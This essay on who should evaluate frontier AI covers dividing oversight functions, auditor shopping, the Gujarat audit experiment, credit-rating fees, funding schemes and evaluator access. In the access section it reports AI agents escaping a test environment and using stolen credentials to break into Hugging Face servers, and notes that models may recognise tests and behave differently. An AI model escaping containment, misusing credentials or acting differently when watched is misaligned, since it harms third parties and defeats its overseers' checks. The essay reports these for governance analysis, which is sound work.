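Whether separation is worthwhile depends on the function. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research that compared auditing in nine cases from other industries. Public bodies, or private auditors they appointed, tended to do more of the testing and judging where risks were high and information was sensitive, but too much public involvement could make the system less efficient. The comparison describes how these industries audit and doesn't prove that they do it well.

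Delay is a particular concern in AI. Kalkar and colleagues note that leading developers average about two months between model releases, so a developer could release several newer models before a year-long review was finished.

The table below describes frontier models in the United States. The gains and costs are judgements, informed by the Boeing case and the proposals discussed below.

| Function | Who does it now | What separation gains | What separation costs |
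|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which risks matter | Mostly developers; legislators in a few states | Attention to harms that developers would rather ignore | Slow decisions; political fashions |
| Writing requirements | Mostly developers, for their own models | The firm can't lower the bar after seeing a result | Rules that age quickly or miss technical details |
| Designing tests | Developers, outside evaluators and government institutes | Tests for failures the developer didn't expect | Scarce experts; access to secret information |
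| Running tests | Developers, with invited outsiders | Less scope to omit or repeat tests selectively | Duplicated work; delay; security risks |
| Judging the evidence | Developers; some outsiders publish reviews | A judge with no product to sell | The judge knows less about the system |
| Granting permission | Developers for release; operators for their own uses | A sales deadline no longer decides | Delayed benefits; an overcautious or compliant regulator |
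| Accrediting evaluators | No established body | Weak evaluators can't vouch for themselves | A new institution that could itself be captured |
| Monitoring and investigating incidents | Mostly developers and operators | Nobody investigates only their own mistakes | Access to private data and logs |
| Withdrawing permission | Mostly developers and operators | Someone can stop a harmful product that still makes money | Disruption for people who depend on it |
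| Hearing appeals | Usually the firm, if anyone | Someone who didn't make the error can correct it | Expense; firms may use appeals to delay action |

Judging the evidence and granting permission are the best functions to separate from the firm where a failure could kill many people. Outsiders who have the model and the instructions can repeat a firm's test, which gives them some protection if the test was badly run, but they have much less protection if the firm gets an alarming result and decides it doesn't matter.

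There is less reason to separate the running of tests from the developer, because the developer has the staff, equipment and knowledge to do it. Requiring developers to register tests in advance and hand over all the results would address much of the problem with letting them run their own tests. Outsiders could then repeat some of the tests, starting with those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold.

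Choosing which risks matter is easy to overlook because it happens before any test. Kalkar and colleagues criticise a draft bill that Anthropic offered to Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a law, even an excellent, fully independent evaluator couldn't trigger government action over a hiring tool that discriminated against thousands of applicants.

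### Mythos 5.2 and the biology threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher of the company's two risk thresholds for biology, which concerns help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic had written the threshold, and it weighed the evidence and decided to release the model. It therefore held at least three of the ten functions, and it had also chosen this risk as one worth a threshold.

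The judgement may well be right. Mowshowitz agreed with it in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in capability. An outside judge using the same tests would have the same problem.

Separation would make the most difference when the evidence is ambiguous. Anthropic could then interpret the threshold narrowly, run more tests or decide that its safeguards made the answer less important. Each choice could be reasonable, but Anthropic would be making them all with a finished model ready to release. A government biologist with the power to delay the release would at least have no stake in the launch date. However, the biologist would need access to the model, which Anthropic can refuse, as it did when it denied the UK institute access to Mythos 5.1.

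### Who should design which tests

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a way to divide up test design between government institutes, private evaluators and developers. Their abstract announces nine criteria, while the chapter that defines them has eight headings. Four concern the risk:

- *Expertise in the risk.* Testing for dangerous virology knowledge takes virologists.
- *Sensitivity of the information.* Some tests require classified material, which most private evaluators can't use, although many biology tests don't need it.
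- *Urgency.* If harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, whoever can build one fastest should do so.
- *Incentives to prevent the harm.* The worse the possible harm, the more the designer's interests should match the public's.

The other four concern the method:

- *Access to the model.* A set of exam questions can be written for models in general, but some methods need the particular model and many attempts with it.
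- *Cost.* The designer must be able to afford the experts, data and computing power.
- *Expertise in the method.* Someone may understand viruses and still not know how to get a model to reveal what it can do.
- *Ease of verification.* Developers can more safely design a test if others can tell whether it works.

The procedure is to identify who can design a test and then choose the most suitable candidate, considering speed and independence. If a capable designer has a conflict of interest, the choice depends on whether a public body would notice a bad test.

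In one of the memo's biology examples, a test checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons. Thurnherr and colleagues would assign this test to government, because its designers might need classified information and deep access to the model. In another example, a test measures how much a model helps novices with information that is already public. For this test, they would fund several private groups and perhaps also require developers to design tests that others can verify. The threshold that Anthropic applied to Mythos 5.2 seems closer to the first example, which suggests a larger role for government than it now has.

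The criteria are not weighted, which matters most for urgency. A developer sees its new model before anyone else and can usually design a test for it fastest. If each release creates an urgent need for new tests, the developer will keep getting the work. Governments could avoid this by funding tests in advance, though that would not settle who should own and update the resulting benchmarks.

### Evidence is not permission

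Someone still has to decide whether to use a system after it does well in an independent test. Konrad and colleagues argue that evidence about how a system works does not by itself give anyone the authority to deploy it.

The paper mainly argues against the view that sensitive uses of AI should wait until researchers can explain a model's internal workings, which it calls the open-box fallacy. Hospitals let surgeons operate without a theory of how surgeons' brains produce decisions, relying instead on training, exams, monitoring, liability and the power to take away a licence. Understanding a model's internals also may not be enough to control it. In one clinical study the paper cites, there was a gap of 53 percentage points between how well researchers could detect hazard information inside a model and how well the model's output reflected it.

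The paper proposes tying permission to a particular use, because models can be good at one task and poor at a similar one. In a field experiment it cites, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but on one complex task beyond the AI's ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than consultants without it.

Konrad and colleagues list six conditions for permission. The use must have a defined scope, and someone independent must be able to check the outputs. The firm must monitor the system after release, and a named person or organisation must answer for it. People affected must be able to challenge decisions, and there must be a procedure for withdrawing the system. Each condition scores 1 if it is present and well documented and 0 if it isn't. The overall score for a deployment *d* is the lowest of the six:

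VC<sub>min</sub>(*d*) = min(*v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>6</sub>)

A single zero therefore blocks permission, and excellent test results can't make up for a missing appeals process. If all six scores are one, the responsible institution may consider the deployment but doesn't have to approve it.

The hiring tool from the earlier example shows why this is useful. New York City requires a recent bias audit, a public summary of it and notice to candidates. Konrad and colleagues point out that a rejected applicant still has no meaningful way to challenge the tool's part in the decision, and that a continuing disparity does not trigger the tool's withdrawal. An employer could have an honest audit and still fail two of the six conditions. Medicine has a different gap. A review of 692 AI medical devices that US regulators had approved found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study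 of performance after release.

The scheme works less well for catastrophic risks. A model that could help design a weapon is dangerous if criminals steal it, whatever uses the developer has approved, and some risks arise while the developer is still training the model or using it internally. Some control over the model itself would therefore be needed, as well as permission for each use. Someone must also decide what counts as "well documented", and if the firm decides, it could give itself all six ones.

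### A proposed division of labour

Kalkar and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for keeping these functions apart. They would license private evaluators as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but restrict what IVOs may decide.

Legislators would decide which risks and uses need independent evaluation, and standards bodies would write the requirements. IVOs would assess particular systems against those requirements. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would use the findings as evidence in deciding what to do. A separate body would decide who qualifies as an IVO and check the quality of IVOs' work. Other bodies would settle disputes over access and findings.

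For an AI tutor used in schools, a committee, not the tutor's maker, would pick an IVO with expertise in both AI and education. The IVO would report to the companies, schools, teachers and parents at different levels of detail. Its reports wouldn't determine whether a school used the tutor.

Under the plan, IVOs should not decide which risks warrant regulation. Kalkar and colleagues include this rule partly to answer the fear that people with strong views about AI could use evaluation to impose their priorities. The rule would also protect evaluators accused of doing so, because they could reply that elected legislators had chosen the risks. It shouldn't prevent an evaluator from reporting an unexpected danger. Kalkar and colleagues allow exploratory work if the evaluator reports it separately from the planned tests.

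The body that designates IVOs should not evaluate AI systems itself. If it did, it would compete with the organisations it supervised and might have to judge methods it also used. A federal discussion draft from June 2026 would probably break this rule, because it would have the Commerce Department's AI standards centre license IVOs, and the centre also tests models. A government could keep the two activities in separate agencies, but would then have to divide a small number of experts between them.

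Most of the institutions in this plan do not exist yet, or have no mandate to oversee IVOs. The plan's designers also work for organisations involved in AI evaluation, which could benefit from a large market for it. The limits they propose on what IVOs may decide count in their favour, because those limits would give evaluators less power than some might like.

### What should stay with the firm

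Developers should keep testing their own models throughout training, when problems are easiest to fix. A developer that left all testing to outsiders would learn about problems late. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, argues that outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems and development processes in depth. The point about knowledge is sound, although the Forum's members have an obvious interest in the conclusion.

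The Forum describes three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's methods and reasoning, testing the model with their own methods, and supplying expertise and staff that the developer lacks. Only the first two provide an independent view of the developer's claims. Outsiders who do the third are closer to extra staff, so a developer shouldn't present their work as independent confirmation.

Firms should also keep decisions about low-risk uses. Kalkar and colleagues accept that internal testing or compliance with existing rules is sometimes enough. Their criteria for requiring an outside evaluation include how severe and reversible the harm could be, how much the system does on its own, and whether affected people can challenge its decisions.

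Most importantly, a firm should keep the power to refuse to release its own model, as OpenAI did when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without needing anyone's agreement. For the most dangerous systems, the developer should still be able to block a release alone, but should need someone else's agreement to go ahead. American aviation works similarly, in that the manufacturer must show that an aircraft complies and the FAA must find that it does. No US body currently has the power to require such agreement for frontier models in general.

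### The objection that nobody will be responsible

If one body writes the requirements, another runs the tests and a third gives permission, each can blame the others when something goes wrong. The developer can point to its certificate, the evaluator can say it only tested what the standard covered, and the standards body can say it never saw the system.

Boeing's case partly supports the objection. The House committee found that poor communication between the FAA's own offices left its staff without a full understanding of MCAS. After the crashes, both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. Dividing work among more organisations could create more such gaps.

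Concentrating the functions in one firm wouldn't remove the problem of unclear responsibility. Boeing held most of the certification tasks for the 737 MAX, and responsibility was still unclear because its employees were acting for both the company and the regulator. A clear division of functions could work better if each had one named holder with a duty to pass on warnings.

Konrad and colleagues propose that every deployment have a "deployer of record", a named organisation with primary responsibility for it. In the hiring example this would presumably be the employer, though the software company and the model's developer would also have duties. The deployer would remain responsible even if an evaluator had approved the tool. Kalkar and colleagues apply the same idea to evaluators. Several may work together on a difficult system, but one must be responsible for the whole evaluation.

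Legislators could still undo this through liability rules. To reward companies that submit to evaluation, Connecticut's pilot programme lets them use a successful verification as supporting evidence in civil cases. To protect evaluators from ruinous claims, the federal discussion draft would shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Under a law that combined the two provisions, a developer could use its verification to defend itself against an injured person's claim, and that person might be unable to sue the evaluator.

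## Who pays the evaluator and who chooses it

Under an auditee-pays model, the firm being evaluated chooses the evaluator, agrees on the scope and fee, and later decides whether to hire it again. Kalkar and colleagues warn that when developers can shop around, evaluators have a reason to make their findings look favourable to win repeat business.

Paying an evaluator and choosing it are separate powers, and a firm can have one without the other. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether to give METR access. In Britain, financial firms pay for "skilled person" reviews even when the regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, appoints the reviewer. A reviewer appointed this way has less to gain by pleasing the firm than one the firm chose.

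### How shopping for an auditor works

Suppose the software company from the earlier example needs a favourable audit to sell its hiring tool. Auditors score the tool for fairness, and their measurement errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of zero. The tool should fail, because its true score is one standard deviation of that error below the pass mark.

A single auditor will pass it only if the error happens to exceed one standard deviation in the tool's favour, which has a probability of about 16%. If the company hires *n* auditors and publishes only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is

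1 − (1 − 0.159)<sup>*n*</sup>

The chance that at least one auditor passes the company is 40% with three auditors, 58% with five and 82% with ten. The auditors are all honest, and the figures would be the same if a charity had paid them. The company gets its pass because it controls which result people see.

The calculation assumes that the auditors' errors are independent and that nobody learns about the failed audits. The table shows the result of dropping each assumption.

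| Auditors hired | Chance of a pass: best result published, independent errors | Best result published, errors correlated at 0.5 | All results published and averaged, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 32% | 4% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| 10 | 82% | 54% | 0.1% |

If auditors all used the same flawed set of sample applications, for instance, their errors would be correlated. Shopping among auditors would then help the company less, and it wouldn't help at all if the errors were identical. But a second opinion would also be less useful to an honest buyer.

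Disclosure has a much larger effect. If the company must register every audit in advance and publish all the results, hiring more auditors makes a wrongful pass less likely, because the auditors' errors tend to cancel out.

A third assumption is that the company doesn't know which auditors are lenient, but in practice it may. An auditor who typically scores tools one standard deviation too high would pass this one on the first attempt half the time, leaving no failed audits to disclose. This matters most for frontier models, where there are too few evaluators for a developer to try ten, but it can still pick the one it expects to be most lenient.

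### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these arrangements comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit, and the plants hired and paid the auditors. The rules looked strict. An audit team could examine at most 15 plants a year, an audit firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

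Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. At the lower price, some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. The sample was all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 plants under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

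1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. The auditor received a fixed fee from a central pool, initially 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover a proper audit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

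To check how truthful the old system was, the team also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that still chose their own auditors. For particles in chimney smoke, those auditors had reported 7% of readings above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59% above it. A suspicious 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

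Under the new system, false reports of this kind fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants assigned to them than at plants that had hired them. So the reform changed how the same firms behaved and didn't just attract more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system were also polluting less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the team's own research centre, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28%. This result is less robust than the one on reporting because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings shrinks the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings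 were genuine. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator rarely shut down plants that were slightly over the limit, but it often issued closure warnings or cut off utilities to those at more than ten times the limit. About a tenth of the plants had lost power or water at least once in the year before the experiment. Honest reports might have changed little if the regulator had usually ignored them.

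The four parts were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on each other. Auditors might take a higher fee without improving their work if nobody checked it, and if plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some checks.

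In 2015 Gujarat's regulator extended a version of the reform to the whole state. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence the match. Firms still pay for their audits, at a fixed price, so taxpayers don't have to, but firms can no longer shop for an auditor.

An AI regulator couldn't count on the same results. Much AI evaluation depends on judgements that are harder to repeat than a measurement of chimney emissions, and no US regulator has a comparable power to shut down a frontier developer after a bad report.

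### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit-rating agencies publish opinions on how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. They used to charge investors, who used the ratings to decide which bonds to hold. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. Because of the four-year gap, researchers can compare the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched.

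*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers were likely to pay higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

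This pattern suggests that fees bought leniency, but the higher ratings may instead have been better informed, because issuers who pay an agency may also tell it more about their finances. Jiang and colleagues can't rule this out because they compared the ratings with Moody's ratings, not with later defaults. An AI developer that pays its evaluator might likewise share more information, though a law could require it to share that information regardless of who pays.

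A fifth of a category is a modest effect, but the damage was much greater before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies rated complex securities built from risky mortgages. The agencies knew that banks could take their business elsewhere if denied the top rating, and in one case that possibility was enough to put pressure on the rating criteria. In *Credit Rating Agencies*, a speech to the US Senate, Franken (2013) quotes an email in which an S&P official proposed discussing changes to the criteria "because of the ongoing threat of losing deals".

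Going back to charging investors wouldn't fully solve the problem. Americans for Financial Reform (2011) pointed out that investors may not want a bond they already own to be downgraded. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes preliminary evidence that clients' investment positions bias ratings when investors pay, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors. An employer that had already rebuilt its recruitment around a hiring tool might similarly not want an audit to find fault with the tool. Investors who don't subscribe can also learn the ratings second-hand, and many commentators blame this free riding for the switch to charging issuers in the 1970s.

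### The plan to assign raters

In 2010 Senators Al Franken and Roger Wicker proposed to stop banks from choosing who rated their securities. A new board, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), would assign an agency to give each complex security its first rating. According to Hamilton (2011), investors would hold a majority of the seats, and the board could not consider which agency the issuer preferred. It would have to publish its method of assignment, and agencies could turn down a job. The board could assign agencies at random or match difficult securities to agencies with the right expertise and, over time, send more work to those whose ratings had proved accurate.

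The Senate passed the amendment with a large majority, but the final law was weaker. It required the SEC to study the idea and then, as Carrier Management (2013) puts it, take action as it saw fit. The SEC's study, published in December 2012, set out the advantages and drawbacks of several plans without choosing one. At a roundtable in May 2013, an S&P representative argued that government assignment could create uncertainty, slow markets and disrupt the flow of capital. Two months later, Franken complained that the SEC still hadn't proposed meaningful reforms.

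The industry's opposition was one obstacle, but the plan also had a weakness, because issuers could still have paid for ratings on top of the assigned one and publicised whichever was highest. Some agencies might also have refused to take part.

Issuers still typically pay the agencies that rate them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies* (2024). It also reports that in March 2024 the three largest agencies were taking 91% of the revenue of all officially registered agencies. Legislators who want an independent body to assign AI evaluators should probably require one in the law itself, because an agency told to study the question may never answer it.

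AI evaluators currently get their funding from philanthropy and from developers. Brundage and colleagues list several other ways to pay them and think payment by regulators or insurers deserves particular attention, since an insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk. But they don't yet recommend a model, because there is so little evidence on how well the alternatives work. The five options below differ mainly in who pays, whether they can stop paying, and who chooses the evaluator.

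### A pooled industry fund

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a common fund to which each leading developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, this would have been about $10–50 million per company, so a few contributions together would have been comparable to the UK AI Security Institute's annual budget of £66 million.

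An independent non-profit would run the fund, define who qualifies as an assessor, and choose and pay the assessors. It would also move assessors to a different company after a set period. The non-profit would be independent partly because competitors that pool money can face antitrust problems.

The main objection to a voluntary fund is that it depends on the goodwill of the firms it examines. A developer that disliked a report could leave, or pay less the next year. Developers could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on what users may post. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to cover six years. An unwelcome ruling therefore doesn't endanger the board's budget, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust.

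The fund's rules could favour the developers too. Koivula and Tlaie would have the Frontier Model Forum bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding, although the Forum represents the companies the fund would examine. Rotating assessors wouldn't be enough to protect their independence. Gujarat limited how long an audit firm could stay with a plant, but auditors still filed false reports.

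### A levy, with a neutral body to assign evaluators

Kalkar and colleagues would make payment compulsory. Their plan works as follows:

1. A law requires companies to pay an evaluation fee in advance. The fee rises with the expected amount of work, on a sliding scale that keeps it proportionate for smaller firms.
2. A fund administrator collects the money. Neither companies nor evaluators have a role in governing it, a public body approves its budget and fees, and it publishes an independent audit of its accounts each year.
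3. The administrator divides the money among five accounts: evaluations; a reserve for repeat tests and incidents; shared methods and new evaluators; public reporting; and running costs.
4. Qualified evaluators bid for the work by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. The administrator first checks that the bids are technically adequate and compares prices only among those that pass. Where several evaluators qualify, it rotates the work or holds a competition.
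5. The company may object that an evaluator has a documented conflict or lacks a qualification, but it may not choose a replacement.
6. The evaluator receives its money in stages, for example after collecting the data and after delivering the final report. It earns no more for a favourable result, and no more for finding more failures.

The software company would pay its fee without knowing who would examine its hiring tool. It could reject an evaluator for working for a competitor, but not for having a reputation for being strict.

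This way of collecting money has precedents. American public companies pay fees that support the board overseeing their auditors, and since 1992 pharmaceutical companies have paid fees that fund the government's review of their drugs. Neither is a precedent for assigning evaluators to companies, because the fees go to a public or quasi-public overseer and companies still hire their own auditors. In 2013 Duflo and colleagues wrote that in every audit market they knew of, the examined party hired the auditor directly.

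S&P's complaint about delay is the most serious objection. A committee that invited bids for each frontier release might still be reviewing the bids when the next model came out. There are also few evaluators to assign. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised groups employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate frontier AI.

The administrator could avoid much of the delay by assigning an evaluator to a developer for a fixed term instead of one release. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need a long time to learn a client's business. Long terms give the evaluator and developer more time to become familiar with each other, but the developer still couldn't reward a friendly evaluator by renewing the contract. The shortage of evaluators is harder to fix. The account for new entrants would help only after they had trained,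 so for the first few years the administrator might have only two or three candidates to choose from.

A levy would also have to deal with the weakness in the Franken–Wicker plan, since a developer could commission further evaluations privately and advertise the best one. Private evaluations should still be allowed, because extra testing finds real problems. But only the assigned evaluation should count towards a legal requirement, and a company that publicises a private evaluation should have to disclose all the others it commissioned on the same question.

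For efficiency, Kalkar and colleagues would place the administrator inside the body that decides which evaluators qualify, but give it separate governance. This compromise is debatable because an evaluator that fell out with the parent body could lose its licence and its income at once.

### Public money

A government can also pay for evaluation out of general taxation, as Britain does through the AI Security Institute. The institute has more than 100 technical staff, several times as many as METR or Apollo Research. Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on money from developers, so developers can't threaten to withhold it.

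Kalkar and colleagues object to public funding because taxpayers would pay to check products that other people profit from. They would charge the companies instead. Public budgets also change with governments.

The fairness objection is weaker for evaluations whose benefits spread widely. Evaluators can use a new test for dangerous biological knowledge on every developer's models, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. Governments can also share the cost with industry. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees oversee and review its research independently of the sponsors, so neither side can easily skew the results.

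Public money doesn't buy entry, however, as Anthropic's refusal over Claude Mythos 5.1 showed.

### Philanthropy and donated computing power

Donors can pay evaluators without waiting for a law or an agreement among competitors. They can also fund work that no developer would commission.

Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field of evaluators. METR's recent fundraising makes the objection about size less convincing, at least for the best-known evaluator. Philanthropy is still unpredictable, since a few large donors could change their priorities. Donors may also have investments in the companies being evaluated, which was part of the case against METR.

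An evaluator can reduce these problems by taking money from many unconnected donors, publishing their names and building a reserve. Computing power is a harder problem, because evaluators need a lot of it and often get it free from the developers they examine. Developers could instead donate it to a common pool shared among evaluators. No developer could then cut off a particular critic, though developers could still shrink the pool by donating less.

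However well funded the charities are, under a voluntary system the developer still chooses which one to admit.

### Fixed fees and random re-checks

An AI regulator could copy the Gujarat package more directly. It would set a fee for each type of evaluation high enough to cover proper work, assign the evaluators, and have a second team repeat a random sample of their tests. The second team shouldn't compete with the evaluators for contracts, or it might gain by discrediting them. The engineering colleges in Gujarat met this condition because the rules never allowed them to audit the plants in the experiment.

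A small sample can be enough. If the regulator re-checked one evaluation in five, an evaluator that slanted five reports would have a 67% chance of having at least one re-checked. This would deter evaluators only if they lost something when caught, such as future assignments.

Re-checks work less well when there is no agreed right answer. For example, two teams could honestly disagree about whether a model would undermine human control. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with the second team, it would earn the most by predicting what that team would say, and it might not report anything new it had noticed.

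The regulator could tie pay to accuracy only for work that a second team can repeat, such as running a fixed set of tests on a saved version of the model. For other work, it would be better to pay evaluators for following the plan they submitted and documenting any changes, as Kalkar and colleagues suggest. A second team could then check from the records whether the evaluator ran the tests it promised and reported all the results, even if the two teams drew different conclusions from them.

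## What evaluators may see and what they may publish

Even an evaluator that no developer pays or chooses may see only what the developer shows it. The developer can also hold a *redaction right*, a contractual power to remove information from the evaluator's report before publication. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn 2026 study of how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

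The software company with the hiring tool could do something similar on a small scale. It might let an auditor test the tool but withhold rejected applicants' complaints, or share the complaints on condition that the auditor never mentions them. Readers of the audit would then get an incomplete picture, even if the auditor were honest and well funded.

### What each kind of access can rule out

A single dangerous answer proves that a model can give one. Ruling out dangerous behaviour is harder, because the evaluator might have asked the wrong questions or tested the wrong version. More access removes some of these doubts. The table is a rough guide.

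| Access | What an evaluator can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | Whether the released system, with its safeguards, gives harmful or biased answers | What the model can do without safeguards; how unreleased models behave |
| The finished model before release | Dangerous abilities, while there is still time to delay the release | What happened during training and internal use |
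| Raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers | Whether the model wrote down a plan to deceive | Reasoning that the model didn't write down |
| Model internals, the calculations inside the model | Signs that the model recognises a test or hides what it knows | Much of what the calculations mean, since researchers can only partly interpret them |
| Checkpoints and training records | When a behaviour began and whether training rewarded it | Training runs that the developer didn't share |
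| Internal usage logs and monitoring records | How the model behaves in real work, and whether monitors catch its misbehaviour | Incidents that nobody recorded |
| Staff interviews and records of decisions | Whether staff follow the published procedures, and who raised concerns | What staff don't know or are afraid to say |

Testing only the finished model comes too late for risks that arise while a developer is using the model internally. Apollo Research adds that many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every use. It also points out that a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

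An incident at OpenAI illustrates the problem of timing. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were looking for information they needed for a task. Apollo points out that the trouble arose long before there was a final model, so testing the final model could not have caught it.

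The different kinds of access also support each other. An evaluator can't ask for a log it doesn't know exists, but an engineer might mention the log in an interview. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report from Anthropic in 2025, the company gave METR existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. The existing documents were probably the hardest for Anthropic to tailor to the review, because staff had written them for other purposes.

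### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to rely on the company's word.

| Level | What the auditor does | Feasibility in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Feasible; the best of existing practice |
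| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted and examines the full range of relevant systems, procedures and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can also rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

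Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They consider the two highest levels out of reach for technical and organisational reasons, and want developers and governments to fund research that would change this.

METR's work at Anthropic since then probably goes beyond AAL-1, because METR saw a great deal of internal data and interviewed staff. But its largest study examined one question, whereas an AAL-2 audit covers a company's risks more broadly. METR also worked largely from data that Anthropic supplied, and had no sure way to confirm that the company had withheld nothing important. AAL-4 is meant to provide that assurance.

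### Access before the September pledges

Redactions used to matter less. In its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, METR redacted some details of a checklist OpenAI had filled in, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. When a reader asked whether the redactions had affected METR's conclusions, METR's Lucas Sato replied that they had not.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, covered four developers. A developer could leave the exercise without the public finding out. This probably made it easier for companies to join, but it meant readers couldn't tell whether others had taken part and left. An evaluator also has a reason to avoid provoking a company that can leave without embarrassment, and METR admitted to having shown restraint.

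METR also limits what its own staff may say. Under the confidentiality rules that METR described in February 2026, only the researchers who evaluate an unreleased model may see its output, and they refer to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". Outside official communications, staff may use only public information when they comment on developers. These rules help persuade developers that METR can keep a secret. They also mean that the outsiders who know a developer best can't contradict it informally, so the public has to wait for an official report, which the developer may be able to redact.

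### The promises of September 2026

In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the pace of frontier AI and to admit embedded evaluators as a first step. On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would also give evaluators employee-level access.

Both companies also joined the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence described earlier. Its promise of an independent external auditor is weaker than Altman's pledge, because a company can hire an auditor and still decide how much the auditor sees. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. He worries that OpenAI is retreating to the weaker commitment, though he hopes the pilots will lead to more.

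Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators had too little access or too few resources, or if developers gave their findings little weight. By December Apollo was in a public dispute with OpenAI about access.

### Anthropic and METR

METR's terms at Anthropic improved considerably during 2026. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, they saw only the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have blocked publication. In October Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The Japanese news editor 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that the team's six members can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff, and that Anthropic has no veto over their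 published risk analysis. Anthropic kept the right to redact non-public information.

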